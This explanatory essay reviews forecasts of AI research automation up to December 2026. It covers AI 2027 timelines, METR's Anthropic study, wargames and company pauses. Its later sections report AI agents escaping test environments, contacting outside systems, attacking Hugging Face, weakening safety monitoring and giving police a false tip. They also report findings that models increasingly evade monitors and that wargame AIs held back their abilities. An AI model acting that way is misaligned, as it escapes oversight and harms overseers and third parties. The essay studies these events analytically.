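The dates in *AI 2027* depend on when a company builds a superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The paper uses two methods to forecast when such a coder will arrive.

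One method extends a trend measured by the evaluation group METR, which times skilled people on software tasks. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025 the horizon was 15 minutes at 80% success, and Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that it doubled every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 250 hours, or about a month and a half of work. An increase from 15 minutes to 250 hours is 1,000-fold and takes about ten doublings. At 4.5 months each, that is 45 months, which gives December 2028.

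In the story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The doublings must get faster for the forecast to come closer to that date. Both forecasters put a 40–45% chance on each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. Ten doublings would then take 29 months and end in August 2027. The forecast also allows for AI tools speeding up the research along the way.

The other method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has timed people for up to eight hours. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to the best AI scores and projected that AI would match the best humans on these tasks in 2026. They then listed abilities such an AI would still lack, including handling huge codebases and working without ready-made tests of success, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. Before counting help from AI, which again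 shortens the wait, Lifland's middle estimates add up to about 43 months, Jurkovic's to 33, and those of professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch to 75.

In a companion forecast of the remaining steps to superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long each step would take human researchers alone, then divided by the progress multiplier. At a multiplier of five, a step that would take people four years takes less than ten months.

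### What critics found in the model

Critics who worked through the equations and code in 2025 found several problems, the most serious of which was in the version where each doubling of AI's horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. In that version of the model, AI can do tasks of any length by December 2028, whether its horizon in March 2025 was 15 minutes or 15 seconds.

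The required horizon also matters much less if each doubling is faster than the last. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years of work, not six weeks. That adds about 28 months to the forecast with steady doublings, but less than eight with accelerating ones.

There were reasons to expect some acceleration. METR's data showed the horizon doubling every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019. And someone who can manage a one-month project can probably manage a two-month one. But the recent trend came from a handful of models, and neither argument justifies the specific figure of 10%.

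The S-shaped curve for RE-Bench needs a maximum possible score, which nobody knew, so the team guessed one. The team also shared a graph that didn't look much like a typical run of its own model, and later apologised for it. A bug in the code made it use a multiplier of 3.06 instead of 1.87 at the halfway point between 1.1 and 8.5. Lifland and Jurkovic reported in December 2025 that the bug had brought the median forward by about nine months. They also added a note that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

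The FutureSearch forecasters' results support that note. Using the same benchmark method, they got a median of 2032, while Jurkovic got 2027 and Lifland 2028, so the date evidently depended more on the forecasters' judgement than on the method. The FutureSearch forecasters added another year for events such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan or trouble at a leading company.

### Forecasts that moved later, then earlier

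In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to feedback, moving the medians of the two methods from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. At the end of December the team replaced the whole model. The new one predicts when an automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
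|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | Not stated |
| November 2026 | AI that can replace all human AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the first year of the AI 2027 scenario with reality and found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. The scenario had AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. AI also sped up research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's team had overestimated how much AI was already helping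 at the start of 2025.

This grade warrants some caution because the team marked its own work, and the result ranges from 58% to 84% depending on how the predictions are averaged. In July 2026, with more data, the team raised its figure to about 75%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the explosive progress it places in 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The forecasts then began to move earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported that coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo now thought that the time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier.

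By August the team wanted a better measure than the time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to full automation. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made the leading companies' engineers twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. On these estimates, the gain would grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

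The starting speed-up was very uncertain. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees had reported an average of 4. With the same growth rate, starting at 4 gives a date of September 2027, and starting at 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. In July Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

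### Research at Anthropic speeds up

That estimate lasted about three months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study, carried out between August and October 2026, in which a small METR team examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. They saw nothing obvious that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year.

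The estimate could be far off. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

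Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document expressed the claim with less certainty, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet by a factor of 2" suggests a smaller speedup than "about 2" would. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

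In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect an AI in 2027 that could replace a company's human researchers, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

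They also calculated that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A simpler calculation gives a smaller lead, with reality roughly on schedule. If algorithms account for half of ordinary progress, as the team assumed in 2025, an overall speed-up of 1.7 requires a progress multiplier of 2.4 (½ × 2.4 + ½ = 1.7), which falls between the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is closer to the truth, reality is behind schedule.

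Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks the team may have gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but thinks people should have shortened their forecasts months earlier. That seems a fair criticism of forecasts that moved by a year or more after one assessment of one company.

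### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against these scenarios in "AI as Normal Technology" (April 2025). They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, building useful products from them, and getting people to adopt the products, which is usually the slowest step. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to reorganise buildings, jobs and training around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and courts to adopt AI especially slowly, because mistakes there can have serious consequences and these fields are closely regulated.

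They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, since a very capable AI has little power if the organisation running it limits what it can access and do. They expect people's jobs to shift towards controlling AI through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns. On this view, Hendrycks's company could let AI write its advertisements for years without giving it a bank account.

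Some evidence suggests that adoption is slow even in software. One study, summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found that coding agents led to more code but not more finished software, because people couldn't review the code fast enough. People who insist on checking everything keep control but lose much of the speed. In the scenario *AI 2027*, however, OpenBrain faces the same bottleneck in April 2027 and has a weaker AI do the checking.

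Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for AI that outside institutions have to adopt. An AI company that uses its own models for research doesn't need to persuade a hospital board or wait for customers. METR's assessment suggests that AI can speed up such a company while most of the economy changes slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about what happens next, since faster research doesn't give an AI control over anything outside the company.

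In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay in Asterisk with members of the *AI 2027* team. Both groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if such AI arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, and that AI shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. They still disagree about when such AI will arrive and whether people will keep it out of those roles.

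### What players do in wargames

Forecasts of AI capability give little indication of what leaders would do with a rival close behind, so some researchers use role-playing games to study this. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which facilitators ran over four years for almost 200 hours in total. Players act as government leaders and company executives, and compete for researchers, computing power and data.

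The game's developers found that "a race dynamic generally emerges" between the companies, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). The companies also tend to emphasise safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Disruptions to the chip supply slow the race without stopping it, and make the world less stable. Governments and technology firms often clash over autonomous weapons but still reach agreements. These findings are the facilitators' observations rather than a tally, so they don't give the percentage of games in which a race emerged.

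The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, with 8 to 14 players in each game and games lasting about four hours. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 in the *AI 2027* scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to the project's *About Us* page, most games end with superintelligence, which may or may not follow its makers' intentions. There are always cyberattacks, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. The project gives no figures for these outcomes or for how often players raced, slowed down or handed decisions to AI.

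The exercise starts with a race already under way, so it is a poor test of whether one would begin but a better test of whether people can stop it. In one variation, the American side wanted a deal, China accepted, and the humans won easily by pausing. In another, a competent and cautious China asked for the pause but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil, and the AIs won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that it matters a great deal which country proposes the deal, as it does in *AI 2040*.

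Players also do things that a scenario writer might not think of. In one game, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them. Agent-4 has the same problem in *AI 2027* but solves it. In another game, an aligned AI held back its abilities to make the transition smoother, and the other players were horrified because they assumed it was plotting.

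Role-play can reveal possible moves and misunderstandings, but we can't use it to estimate the odds of a real race. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had become races, then by the rule of thumb from Hendrycks's advertising example, we could be about 95% confident that more than 93% of such games would. That would still apply only to games with similar rules and players. People who volunteer for an exercise about AI have usually thought about the subject, and nobody loses a real company or a real war. An afternoon also leaves little time to simulate elections and court cases, or for players to change their minds.

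### Real companies pause, briefly

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to search for information in a closed test environment found a gap in the network filters and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while ChatGPT kept running.

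This was OpenAI's second pause in three months. Its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and the security improvements OpenAI made afterwards were not enough, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the September escape happened. It also stopped giving its most advanced models internet access during training, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

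No incident preceded Anthropic's delay of its next large training run. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvements in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that safety work could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026) in *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*. In November, Amodei announced a six-week delay, which moved the start of the training run to January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing models to safety and related projects, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

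Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using the AI Futures Project's model, Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the progress still happens because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

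Amodei also promised to try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept it up throughout the intelligence explosion, and that the 60 to 90-day wait Amodei wants the law to require would delay it by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The waits have a limited effect because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures are rough because the forecasting model had just failed to predict METR's result.

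These pauses count against the simplest version of the race assumption, in which nobody dares to stop. OpenAI stopped for only 11 days, though, and Anthropic chose a delay that slows its progress only a little. Both are much smaller than the slowdown in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain goes back to a weaker model and loses its lead. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei still considers halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, which is also the argument OpenBrain's leaders find most persuasive. Lifland would pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China.

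### Agents that work around oversight

In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which models had got out of badly configured test environments and reached real computers. Two affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had given Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and filled in incomplete visa applications on a government website.

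Three cases in 141,000 is about one in 47,000. At that rate, Agent-4's 300,000 copies would produce about six escapes a day if each did one comparable task a day. A better test environment would lower the rate, and a more capable AI might raise it.

Most of these incidents look like an agent pursuing its task too stubbornly, or taking real actions when it should only have been practising. The same may be true of the OpenAI agents that weakened the company's safety monitoring. None of this is evidence of an AI with secret long-term goals. In the terms of *AI 2027*, these systems resemble Agent-3, which is misaligned but not plotting, more than Agent-4. But monitors find only the incidents that an AI fails to hide, so we could learn little from such a record about an AI that hid things well.

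Models may also be getting better at hiding what they are doing. In a December report, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer models, when asked, can better control what their written reasoning reveals. When researchers told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions more often than older models did. The institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

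Developers responded to the real incidents better than *AI 2027* might lead us to expect. OpenAI abandoned a training run, and both OpenAI and Anthropic cut internet access and published what had happened. In the story, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and continues. But the real incidents were easier to act on, because an agent that contacts an outside computer leaves clear evidence, while the case against Agent-4 rests on ambiguous signs. In 2019, Paul Christiano thought people would probably avoid the catastrophe in his story, but he is now more worried. According to Mowshowitz, he said in November 2026 that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause.

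### What people had handed over by December 2026

People had given AI a good deal of work by then, but in most areas they still made the decisions.

| Step in the scenarios | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI clearly speeds up a leading company's research | Reached | METR's estimate for Anthropic |
| AI carries out research tasks on its own | Partly reached | Anthropic's figures, which Lifland and colleagues project to full automation in late 2027 |
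| AI builds its successor without human involvement | Not reached | Amodei says AI can't yet do this |
| AI suggests targets to military staff | Reached | The American Maven programme |
| AI controls nuclear retaliation | Not reached | American and Chinese statements of 2024 |
| Political leaders ask AI for advice | Partly reached | Sweden's prime minister |
| Leaders approve almost everything AI proposes | Not reached | No known case |
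| A government merges its AI companies into one project | Not reached | The leading companies remain separate |

The evidence is strongest for AI research, although the most useful evidence is secret. In the scenarios, the important change comes when the AI company no longer needs its human researchers, because they can then no longer slow anything down by disagreeing. Anthropic hadn't reached that point in October, but METR saw no obvious obstacle to reaching it.

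There is much less public evidence about the military. The American armed forces use Maven to pick out possible targets from images and other data, but people decide whether to strike. The Defense Department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each strike, so commanders could delegate much more without breaking it. The position on nuclear weapons is clearer, because the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. But their statement didn't provide for inspections, and the commanders in the short war story by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside also insist on human control until warning times shrink.

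In government, AI mostly gives advice and does routine work. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked AI for a second opinion, but that is much less reliance than in the scenario where officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day. An American government memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, directs federal agencies to use more AI but requires human oversight where it could seriously affect people's rights or safety. Albania appointed an AI called Diella as minister for public procurement in September 2025, but the prime minister remained responsible for it. Diella therefore gained a formal title and perhaps very little effective authority, whereas in most of the scenarios AI gains effective authority without a formal title.

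The American government has also shown that it can still overrule AI companies. In June 2026 it took Anthropic's best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's, according to Parekh. Such an order can stop customers from relying on a model. That would matter in December 2027 of the race ending, when officials can't imagine working without Agent-5. It would have less effect on the earlier steps at OpenBrain, because a company can keep using a model for its own research without selling it.
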